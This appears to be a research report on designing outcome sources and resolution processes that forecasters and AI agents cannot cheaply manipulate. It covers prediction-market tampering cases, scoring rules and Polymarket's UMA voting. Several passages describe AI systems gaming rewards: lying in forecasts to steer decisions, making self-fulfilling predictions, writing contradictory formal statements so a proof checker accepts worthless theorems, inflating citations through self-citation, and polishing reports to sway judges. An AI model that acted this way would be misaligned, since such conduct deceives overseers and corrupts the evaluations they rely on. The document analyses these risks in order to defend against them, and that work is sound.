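- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If *FutureWorld* hid 2% of its 500 daily forecasts, it would have at most ten scores a day to learn from.
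- People must do without the hidden forecasts, even when the question is urgent. If they ask a second oracle the same question instead, the first can anticipate this, and its answer will assume that people have read the second one's.
- The automatic scorer needs an outcome it can measure. An oracle can say whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment in the hidden cases too.
- The oracle must not be able to manipulate the scorer.

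Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of harmless answers. That may stop it from persuading people to give it more power, but it does not stop self-fulfilling forecasts. An oracle allowed only to name the share that will rise most can still lead investors to buy that share and push up its price.

### Forecasts with conditions, and forecasters who compete

A forecast often affects an event only through a decision that somebody makes after reading it. In that case the forecaster can give a separate probability for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the example of Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose a large outbreak will happen unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does only if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above 50%.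 Then no single probability can be accurate, because a forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and a lower one allows it. But a forecast that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it is correct whatever the government does.

Even when an accurate forecast is possible, it may not earn the best score. Suppose a hospital must choose between two treatments and will pick the one with the better forecast. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to choose A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead claims that A cures only 20%, the hospital chooses B and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The lie about A goes unpenalized because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, applied to the forecast for the chosen option, removes the incentive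 to lie for every way forecasts might affect decisions.

They offer two remedies. One pays the forecaster mainly according to how well the decision turned out, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the example, the treatments differ by 25 percentage points, so a bonus worth less than that cannot make it profitable to recommend B. This requires the decision-maker to value every outcome and know roughly how far apart the options are. It also no longer separates rewards for accuracy from rewards for results, so a forecaster that can act in other ways has a reason to produce recoveries, or to get the hospital to record them.

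The other remedy charges the forecaster only for its inaccuracy, (p − q)², and removes the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability. Applied to the charging standard, it would charge nothing for the accurate forecast and 0.01 for a forecast of 1. But q is unknown, so somebody has to estimate it from several comparable cases. If the event happened in a share m of n cases, Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the inaccuracy is

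(m − p)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1).

This is correct on average for any n of at least 2. It suits a hospital with many similar patients but is no use for a single election.

Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the hospital towards the more predictable treatment, because that makes the task easier for everyone. The hospital picks the treatment with the highest forecast cure rate from any forecaster. If two forecasters both claim that A cures only 20%, either can instead report the true 50%. The hospital then chooses A, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.09. Hudson proves that with this kind of competition the hospital chooses the better treatment in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes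 alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

Making the forecasts conditional matters as much as making the forecasters compete. Suppose two systems make unconditional forecasts about the charging standard, but manufacturers see only the first. If the second reports 2/3 and the first reports 1, the true probability becomes 0.9. The first then has an expected loss of 0.10 and the second 0.144, so the first wins by moving the probability towards its own forecast. *Future-as-Label* similarly measures each forecast against the average of four, but that would probably not prevent this problem if somebody published one of the four.

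Conditions also need enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes. A prediction that the professor will not enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, so the forecaster can still influence the result.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training accounted for how each prediction changed the decision, so that manipulation would be as easy to learn as possible. Ordinary training produced a model that was very accurate about the chosen action but increasingly wrong about the others, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competition, both the accuracy and the decisions kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that gave the model no chance to manipulate.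 The evidence is limited to this simulation, and the proofs assume that all forecasters know the same facts.

### Questions that nobody can ever check

Some questions never get an answer, such as how many people would have died in an epidemic under a policy that the government rejected. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying forecasters on such questions by comparing their forecasts with a better-informed forecaster's instead of with the outcome.

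Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all earlier forecasts and states a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so this person's probability r stands in for the truth. A forecaster who changed the market's probability from p_old to p_new receives

r × log(p_new / p_old) + (1 − r) × log((1 − p_new) / (1 − p_old)).

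Suppose someone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. The payment is 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and −0.17 if it is 0.4. The formula rewards moving the market towards its final forecast.

Forecasters could try to mislead the reference forecaster, who reads their reports. They would benefit from making this person more certain, because agreement on an extreme probability pays more than agreement on a moderate one. This is the same problem as with the charging standard, with the last forecaster's opinion in place of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k forecasters a flat fee. Each of the others is followed by at least k people, including the reference forecaster, and the new information these people bring dilutes any attempt to mislead. The possible influence shrinks by a constant factor with each additional independent forecaster. If that factor is 0.9, thirty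 forecasters reduce the influence to about 4% of its initial size.

Because the market stops at random, nobody knows in advance who the reference will be. If the organisers want about 30 scored forecasts and a buffer of 10, they set α to 1/40. Each forecaster then has a 78% chance that at least ten others will follow, and gets the flat fee if fewer do. With a large enough k, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and have information that is independent of each other's once the truth is given.

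Such a price may not be tied to the truth, because the payments depend only on what other forecasters report. If everybody expects the final forecast to follow a popular belief, it pays to follow that belief too. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that forecasters who all repeat the same number earn nothing, because nobody has moved the market. Even so, honesty is only one of several equilibria, and in another, everybody swaps the meanings of yes and no.

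Experiments with people give some reason for concern. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that pay people by comparing their reports, and finds only sparse, weak evidence that they work. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more honest. However, the game was unusually simple and participants played it many times, which made coordination easy.

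An experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 participants was more encouraging. The researchers paid some participants for predicting the answers of expert forecasters. These participants were more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy, and not significantly less accurate than those scored against real outcomes. But the researchers had scored the experts themselves against real outcomes, so the scheme still depended on those outcomes indirectly. Lehmann also notes that a proper scoring rule works even if verification is unlikely. If a laboratory will repeat one of ten studies, chosen at random, forecasters have a reason to be honest about all ten. If even a few questions can be checked against real outcomes, random checks are probably safer than a market checked only against its own predictions.

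### A thousand copies of one forecaster

A self-resolving market depends on later forecasters adding new information. If they are AI agents, many of them may be copies of the same model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often such copies make the same mistakes. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between the errors of any two copies was about 0.70. For N forecasters with an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

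N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand copies are worth about the same, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. The researchers tested up to 40 copies and calculated the figure for 1,000. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% at every size tested, no better than a single copy's 70%.

Some of the similarity comes from the training that makes models agreeable to people. The correlation in Tulu 3, another model of the same size, rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after training on human-style preferences between answers. It rose similarly in a version with 70 billion parameters. The correlation between models from different developers was only about 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

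The exact figures may not carry over to real forecasting. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz about popular misconceptions, where models that learned from similar texts are especially likely to share errors. Most of the models were also small by current standards. But even a much lower correlation would be a problem for a self-resolving market. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents would provide only as much information as about five independent ones. If all ten agents in a buffer are copies of one model, they may all accept the same misleading forecast, and the last copy will then confirm it as the truth.

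## Which sources of a verdict are hardest to influence?

Checking forecasts or projects against real outcomes helps only if nobody can cheaply change the record of those outcomes. How safe a record is depends partly on the reward at stake. Interfering with it pays when

Δ × R > C + d × F.

R is what a favourable verdict is worth, Δ is how much the interference raises the chance of getting it, C is the cost of interfering, d is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty.

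Suppose, with invented figures, that getting access to a thermometer costs $500, that interference has a 30% chance of being detected and bringing a $40,000 penalty, and that it raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The expected cost of interfering is then $12,500, so it is profitable if a favorable verdict is worth more than $25,000. The same thermometer is therefore safe for settling a friendly wager but not a $100,000 contract.

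An AI agent in training doesn't face fines or prison, so detection deters it only if the developers reduce its reward as a result. Without that penalty, the threshold in this example drops from $25,000 to $1,000.

### Eight kinds of source

Nobody has measured the common sources on one scale, so the order below, from hardest to easiest to influence, is a judgment. It assumes that the party being evaluated is an outsider with modest resources.

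| Source | Who can change it | Cost | Chance of detection | Does its keeper have a stake in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whoever writes the formal statement or controls the checker | High, unless the agent writes the statement | High if experts read the statement | No |
| Official statistic | Staff, the government, or many respondents together | High for outsiders, lower for a government | Fairly high over time, because related figures should agree | Often, if the government wants a good figure |
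| Market price | Anyone with enough money | Low for a few seconds, very high for months | High if trades are public, but intent is hard to prove | Traders may have bet on it |
| Physical sensor | Anyone who can reach the device or its data link | Low for one unguarded device | High if other instruments are nearby | Usually not |
| Expert panel | The members, whoever selects them, and whoever supplies the evidence | Moderate | Low for subtle influence | Yes, since answering it is their job |
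| News report | The reporter, the editors and their informants | Low for one reporter, high for many outlets | High for threats, lower for false tips | Usually not |
| Citations | Any author of a paper | Low per citation | Moderate, because unusual clusters stand out | Authors gain from their own counts |
| User ratings | The evaluated system, in every conversation | Almost nothing | Low | Yes, but users may prefer a pleasant answer |

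A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, so flattery has no effect on it. The weak point is the statement being proved. Anything follows from assumptions that contradict each other, so an agent that writes its own formal statement could include such assumptions and prove whatever it likes, and the checker would correctly accept the proof of a worthless theorem.

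Statistical offices calculate inflation from prices at many shops, so an outsider would have to alter a lot of those prices to change the figure. A government could influence it more easily, because it controls the statistical office's budget and may want a low number. Statistical offices also revise their figures, so the criteria have to specify which release counts.

A record-keeper with no stake in the question has no reason to favour either side, but it also has no reason to guard against tampering. An airport, for example, runs its thermometer for pilots, not for people who bet on the temperature. A panel set up to answer one question will probably take more care, but the agent knows exactly whom to win over. Whoever pays the panel may also have influence over it, as companies may over the auditors they pay.

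### A thermometer at an airport

Until April 2026, Polymarket settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from one automatic station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Météo-France, the national forecasting office, runs the station. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature recorded there jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, and that both times the spike became the day's high.

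On the second evening, the temperature had already fallen from a peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C. It then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes, while the humidity plunged. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume.

Several people quickly noticed the readings. Traders and independent meteorologists discussed them on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies insurance that pays out automatically under set weather conditions, was already watching the station for his clients and reported the data to Météo-France. Technicians inspected the equipment, and Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. In *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, Kennedy, Courbebaisse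 and Baudier Kim quote Météo-France describing the offence as "tampering of an automated data processing system".

Nobody has publicly established what caused the spikes or whether the winning trader was involved, and the police investigation does not appear to have produced a public result. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions a hair dryer, a lighter and a lucky coincidence as possible explanations. Coincidence is hard to believe because there were two sudden evening spikes, both on days of unusually heavy betting, but this doesn't show who was responsible.

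If somebody did heat the sensor, the criteria made the result easy to change, because a daily high depends on a single moment. A 5°C spike lasting twelve minutes would raise the day's average temperature by only about 0.04°C. A rule could also require a temperature to last half an hour before it counts.

On April 19 Polymarket switched to the station at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. The bets no longer depended on the suspect instrument, but they still depended on a single one. Comparing readings from the two airports would have been safer, since real warm air would normally show up at both.

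The bets also put at risk people who had no part in them. Hallali pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. Météo-France could hardly prevent such bets by refusing to take part, because anyone can write a contract on public data. In July 2026 the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, saying that the site promotes illegal gambling. According to its notice, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), users had got around an earlier block on transactions from France.

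### A price that anyone can push

Moving the price of bitcoin can be cheap if only one moment counts, even though it sounds much harder than warming a thermometer. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a five-minute Polymarket contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell bitcoin just before settlement, when the market declares the outcome and pays the winners.

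The contract launched on February 12, 2026. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 of these one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and about $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The smaller market still seems to have moved the larger one. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of the window rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was still close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to decide the outcome. In those close windows, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would normally last.

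Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the largest late imbalance relative to earlier trading in the same window. When the late orders went against a side that Polymarket's traders gave at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in the other windows.

An example with partly invented figures shows why this would be attractive. A trader buys 10,000 contracts on the unlikely side at 5 cents each, for $500. If a push raises the chance of winning from 1% to 34%, the expected payout rises from $100 to $3,400. Suppose the push costs $300, because the trader has to buy $300,000 of bitcoin and sell it at a loss of 0.1%, including fees. After subtracting the $500 and the $300, the expected profit is $2,600. Such pushes were more common at night and at weekends, when fewer people trade and the same money moves the price further.

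The 34% does not by itself prove manipulation, because real news in the last ten seconds would also cause a burst of orders and overturn the favourite. Another innocent explanation is hedging, in which traders who have sold the contract buy bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues reply that a nearly decided contract leaves almost nothing to hedge, and that hedgers would build up their positions during the window instead of waiting for its last seconds.

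The study also labels 821 of about 243,000 trading accounts as manipulators. Together they made $8.2 million in the suspect windows over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. An account had to profit in those windows to get the label, so some may just have been lucky. But as a group, the labeled accounts roughly broke even in all the other windows, which is stronger evidence of manipulation.

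Using many exchanges did not prevent the problem, because they behaved much like one source. Polymarket took its price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges and uses middle values so that one odd price has little effect. But traders who profit from price gaps between exchanges keep the prices close together, so moving the price on one exchange moves it on the others.

The best evidence comes from a rule change that Polymarket announced about two weeks after Bloomberg had reported the study's first version. From August 14, after a week with a shorter average, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds had only a sixth as much effect. Large late orders against a 90% favourite overturned it 27% of the time in the 79 days before the change and 2.5% of the time in the 79 days from August 14.

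Part of that fall is arithmetic, because late news also moves an average less. But the traders' behaviour changed too. The extra orders in close windows disappeared, and so did the extra price reversals that had followed them. It is hard to see why orders driven by real news or hedging would have stopped so abruptly. Dai and colleagues found no sign that manipulators had started spreading their orders over the full minute.

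A longer contract also seems safer. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled on the same kind of price as the five-minute one, but late order flow rose by only about 7% when it closed, with no detectable effect on bitcoin's price. Ordinary trading usually moves the price further from its starting point in fifteen minutes than in five, so a push of the same size changes the outcome less often.

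These were human traders, or programs working for them, so the study is not evidence of how often AI agents would do the same. It does show that the amount of money in a source is a poor guide to its safety. A source's safety depends on how much it costs to move it at the moment the criteria specify.

### People who write the record

The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that on November 15, around the time one of these bets resolved, the map showed a Russian advance that had not taken place.

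According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, users had bet $1.3 million on the question, and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%. The false advance was gone from the map by the next morning, after Polymarket had paid the winners.

The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) admits to an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologises for it, but doesn't mention bets or say who made the change. It dates the edit to the night of November 15 to 16, US Eastern time, which is later than 404 Media's report implies. The institute then removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute did not confirm this. The timing makes betting a plausible motive, though nobody has proved it.

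An insider can change such a map in minutes with almost no effort. The edit was discovered within days, partly because the losing bettors had a reason to look. The institute now posts a note on the map while its staff are changing it, and another when the day's version is final. A resolver who waits for the second note will not mistake a draft for the final version, but waiting would not help against an insider who could mark a false map as final.

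A backup source would not necessarily have helped either. The rules of a related contract, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, allow a second map, from the Ukrainian project DeepState, to be used if the institute's map is unavailable. A false map is still available, so the backup would not be used. The rules also disregard any loss of the town after its capture, so a correction the next day would presumably come too late. A rule that required the second map whenever the two differed would be harder to exploit.

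Neither organisation wants this role. The institute told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting, and Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports a similar complaint from DeepState. Both groups make maps for people who follow the war and can wait a day for a correction. Safeguards that suit those readers may be too weak when an edit decides $1.3 million in bets overnight.

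In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a reporter for the Times of Israel, said that Polymarket users had threatened him to make him change a report about a missile strike outside Jerusalem. He had written the report to inform his readers, but strangers had money riding on its wording. Insurance Journal mentions his claims among the concerns about prediction markets.

A threat takes almost no effort to send and can frighten a reporter even if the sender never intends to carry it out. But the reporter knows about it and can tell the public, as Fabian did. A false tip is harder to detect, because it works only if the reporter believes it. Smith and colleagues found that AI overseers similarly recognised threats much more reliably than false claims. Asking for two news reports instead of one helps if the reporters investigated independently, but not if the second outlet copied the first.

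### Citations as a reward

Thousands of researchers contribute to citation counts, and most of them cite a paper because they find it useful. This makes citations an appealing reward for AI systems that do research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use them in what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback.

The first step was to train a model, Scientific Judge, to tell which of two papers had more citations. The training data was about 720,000 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar time, but one had significantly more citations. The model read the titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

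The version with 30 billion parameters chose correctly in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score about 25%. Scientific Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after the period covered by its training data. It also predicted with 88.5% accuracy which of two conference submissions had received better reviews.

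Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up idea. Scientific Thinker produced several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

To test the result, the researchers had three other language models vote on which ideas had more potential. They preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases. But when the researchers used a judge with no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the improvement.

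Scientific Judge's reward was more independent than Scientific Thinker's. Scientific Judge could not change the citation counts of existing papers, just as the forecasters in *Future-as-Label* could not change past events. Scientific Thinker's reward came from another model that saw only a title and an abstract, so Scientific Thinker could gain by making an idea sound important, whether or not the idea would work. The voting models may have been susceptible to the same influence. Nobody carried out the proposed research, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

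A trained system could influence citation counts if it published papers and its developers used updated counts in the next round of training. Suppose one of its papers gets 8 citations from other researchers in two years, while a comparable paper by a human team gets 12. If the system writes 50 papers a year and cites its earlier paper in one out of ten, it adds 10 citations over the two years. Its paper then leads by 18 to 12, and the next judge would learn to prefer it.

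Researchers often cite their own earlier work, and sometimes they should. But this reward would favour more self-citation than is useful to readers, even if no system planned it.

Influence could also spread through other people. If researchers used the judge to decide what to read, they would cite the papers it ranked highly, making its predictions partly self-fulfilling. Many labs might also train their agents with the same judge. The agents could then favour the same topics and cite each other's papers without coordinating.

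Developers could exclude citations from the system's own papers if they know which papers it wrote. Citations from other labs' agents would be harder to judge, because some of them would reflect real merit. The safest option is to use only citation counts from before such systems began to publish. A judge trained on those counts would avoid this kind of influence, but its standard for a promising paper would slowly become outdated.

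### Several sources or one narrow one

Using several sources raises the cost of influence if one action cannot change them all. Suppose a verdict depends on three sources, and an agent has a 20% chance of falsifying each one independently. If two of the three must say yes, the agent's chance of producing a false yes is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If all three sources must report yes, the chance of a false yes falls to 0.8%. But an agent that wants to prevent a true yes has to falsify only one source, and it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. The safer rule depends on which error would benefit the agent. If all three sources copy the same report, the chance of a false verdict is 20% under either rule, the same as with a single source.

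One could instead use a single narrow source that is very hard to influence, but such sources often measure only a small part of what matters. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that anyone needed it. Repeating an experiment shows whether the measurement was sound, but people still have to judge how important the question was.

Suppose a research agent has ten hours. An hour of careful measurement adds 1 point of real value, which another laboratory can check. An hour spent finding a more important question adds 2 points, but only a panel can recognise them. An hour of polishing the report adds no real value but raises the panel's score by 4 points.

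If the reward depends only on the laboratory, the agent spends all its time on measurement and produces 10 points of value, although it could have produced 20. If the reward depends only on the panel, the agent spends all its time on polishing and produces no value. Mixing the two scores does not help in this example, because whatever weight the panel gets, an hour of polishing earns twice as much as an hour on the question. The agent therefore never works on the question.

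The panel's judgment becomes useful once polishing has less effect on it, for instance if the panel reads only a standard form that leaves little room for presentation. If that reduced the gain from polishing to 1 point an hour, the agent would do best to work on the question whenever the panel's score made up more than a third of the reward.

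## How do prediction markets and forecasting platforms protect the decision on outcomes?

Even when nobody can alter a source, somebody has to read it, apply the criteria and declare an outcome. Anyone who can sway that decision does not need to alter the source. Prediction markets have a lot of experience with this problem because a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so every trader on the losing side would profit from a false verdict. The traders in these cases and the staff and voters who decide the outcomes are mostly people, so the lessons apply to AI agents only by analogy.

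### Staff who decide

Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events, settles them itself. An operations team checks each outcome against a source that the contract named in advance, such as an official statistic or a league result, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

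Kalshi has less reason to cheat than a bookmaker, who pays winners from their own funds, because a prediction market collects enough money beforehand to pay whichever side wins. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of market designs, that such an operator has no need to fight a fair payout. That argument doesn't cover an employee who has secretly placed a bet. Traders also depend on a single organisation, whose staff must review every market, and this becomes expensive as the number of markets grows.

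Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people compete for points and sometimes prizes instead of betting, also decides outcomes itself. Only its administrators can resolve questions, and its competition rules give it "sole discretion" over the result. Forecasters have no vote, but they can argue about a resolution in the comments, so the administrators hear from the people who know the question best. In its etiquette guidelines, Metaculus asks forecasters to disclose what they stand to gain, for example by stating how many points they would win.

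Metaculus also avoids hard decisions by being selective about its questions. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, it rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. This keeps decisions quick and fairly uncontroversial, but a developer who wants to reward an AI agent for six months of research can't limit itself to questions that are so easy to resolve.

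Metaculus lets users resolve their own questions only if the questions are private. Points from these questions do not count towards a user's overall score or ranking, so users get no reward for grading themselves.

Staff also have to decide what to do when the named source is wrong. Under Metaculus' *Question Checklist*, a question is about the true answer, not what a particular source reports, unless the question's author stresses otherwise. An administrator could therefore disregard a falsified map or a faulty thermometer. Following the source strictly can produce odd results. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from a16z crypto, describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, which relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office didn't update its site until November 13, so traders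 who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Metaculus' default would avoid such results, but it gives administrators more discretion, which makes their independence more important.

### A proposal that stands unless somebody objects

Polymarket leaves most of its decisions to outsiders, through a service called UMA. (People in this field call any mechanism that reports outcomes to a market an "oracle".) Polymarket describes the steps in its user documentation:

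1. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward.
3. After a dispute, somebody makes a second proposal, which again stands unless somebody disputes it.
4. If somebody does, people who hold UMA's token debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote. A disputed question takes four to six days in all.

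This takes little effort because most outcomes are obvious. Kota reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. This usually indicates haste rather than fraud.

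The bond discourages careless proposals. Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts the reward at $2, so a proposer with no other interest in the market should risk the $750 bond only if at least 99.7% sure of the answer. But the bond hardly deters someone with a large position. A trader who already holds a million losing shares could make $1 million from a false proposal while risking only $750, which is profitable on average unless the chance of a dispute is above 99.9%.

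Traders on the other side protect a large market because they are watching and would lose money if they stayed silent. A small market may have no such watchers. The Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which discusses a baseball market that resolved wrongly, notes that the system assumes "someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals". A developer who treated silence from reviewers as approval would give an AI agent a reason to submit its worst work when the reviewers were busy.

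### A vote that a few wallets can decide

UMA's voters stake tokens, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. Ballots stay secret until voting closes. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. If everybody wants to vote with the majority, the truth is an obvious point to agree on.

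Hochgürtel, in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, objects that this pays voters to predict the majority instead of judging the case. A voter who is certain that the answer is No, but thinks Yes has a 70% chance of winning, does better by voting Yes. Hochgürtel also argues that disputes tend to arise when no answer is obvious, and that voters can then converge on a shared prejudice or a popular misreading. The large share of "too early" verdicts suggests that many disputes have a plain answer, so this objection probably applies to a minority of votes, though those may be the ones with the most at stake. The incentive also exists without money. Hypothesis' *Question Resolution* describes a small forecasting platform whose users resolve questions themselves and earn a "Faith" rating for agreeing with the majority.

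In March 2025, a vote resolved a Polymarket contract to a clearly false outcome. The contract, which had about $7 million in trading volume, paid out if Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues recount that there was no qualifying agreement, which anyone could check. Somebody still proposed Yes, others challenged the proposal, and the vote confirmed it. Rahman and colleagues cite the case in discussing how honest voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer. Secret ballots give limited protection, because a large holder can still announce a position.

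A few people could force a result by voting together. In 2025, according to Rahman and colleagues, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the 13 largest controlled more than the 65% that a result needs to pass. The votes in the five largest wallets were enough to block a result, because the remaining voters had less than 65%. The number of people involved is uncertain, since one person can own several wallets. Token holders may also bet on the questions they vote on, so they can profit from a result they help decide.

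Some of this has changed since. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*, a July 2026 security review, describes software that adds controls to UMA's process. Administrators can restrict who may propose outcomes and can change the bond for individual questions, and a trusted operator must complete settlement. If a question gets stuck, a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can set the result directly. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes a similar emergency power for groups of questions of which exactly one can be true, in case the normal process produces two winners or none.

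With these controls, an operator could refuse to settle a question after a captured vote. But traders now depend more on the operators, whom the July audit assumes to be honest and competent, and the software sets no limit on how long a question can stay open. The audit shows which powers exist but not how often anyone uses them. Polymarket still tells its users that anyone can propose an outcome. Complaints have also continued. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

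### What a false outcome has to cost

Suppose an event has clearly not happened, and shares that pay $1 if it did are trading at 2 cents. An attacker buys a million of them for $20,000. If the attacker then captures the vote, the shares pay $1 million, a gain of $980,000. To make such attacks unprofitable, a voting system has to meet one condition:

stake that the false voters lose > gain from the false outcome.

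Liu and colleagues derive a requirement for each market from this. If an attacker needs a fraction α of the voting stake to control the result, and could gain at most G, then voters must commit a total stake of at least G / α. With α = 0.65, the example requires

$980,000 / 0.65 ≈ $1.51 million.

Attackers with 65% of that stake would risk $980,000 to gain $980,000, so the attack would at best break even.

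UMA doesn't reliably meet the condition, however much its voters stake. The winning vote counts as the right answer, so attackers who win keep their stake, and the honest minority pays the penalty. The main deterrent is that a scandal might lower the token's price. If the attackers' tokens were worth $10 million, the price would have to fall by 9.8% to cancel their gain. Rahman and colleagues warn that a fall in price also makes it cheaper to take control of the next vote.

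Liu and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the vote but lets a second body punish the voters. It works as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome with a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it.
2. For a challenged market, the protocol estimates the largest possible gain from the money still riding on the outcome, and calculates the required stake. It offers a reward for voting, and voters commit stake to the market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.
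3. The vote decides the outcome and traders receive their money at once, but the winning voters' stake stays locked.
4. While it is locked, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted second tier. If this body finds that the vote was false, the voters behind it lose their stake, which goes to compensate the traders they harmed. The original payout stands.

The same stake can back several markets, within limits. A voter with $1 million at stake could be the sole backer of either of two markets that each require $600,000, but not of both, because together they require $1.2 million. Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from a false outcome in any set of markets that passes their test.

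Voters also need a reason to take part, since checking the evidence takes time. The protocol divides a fixed reward among them in proportion to their stake. If checking costs $4, a voter with a third of the stake will take part only if the reward is at least $12. Liu and colleagues estimated the necessary rewards by running a simulation on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026, using the stakes that UMA's voters held at the time. Past votes don't show what checking cost, so they assumed averages of $0.20 for a check with AI help, $1 for five minutes of human work and $4 for twenty. In 99% of the markets that could go ahead, the necessary reward was no more than about $20 with AI help, $120 for five minutes of human work and $480 for twenty. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these.

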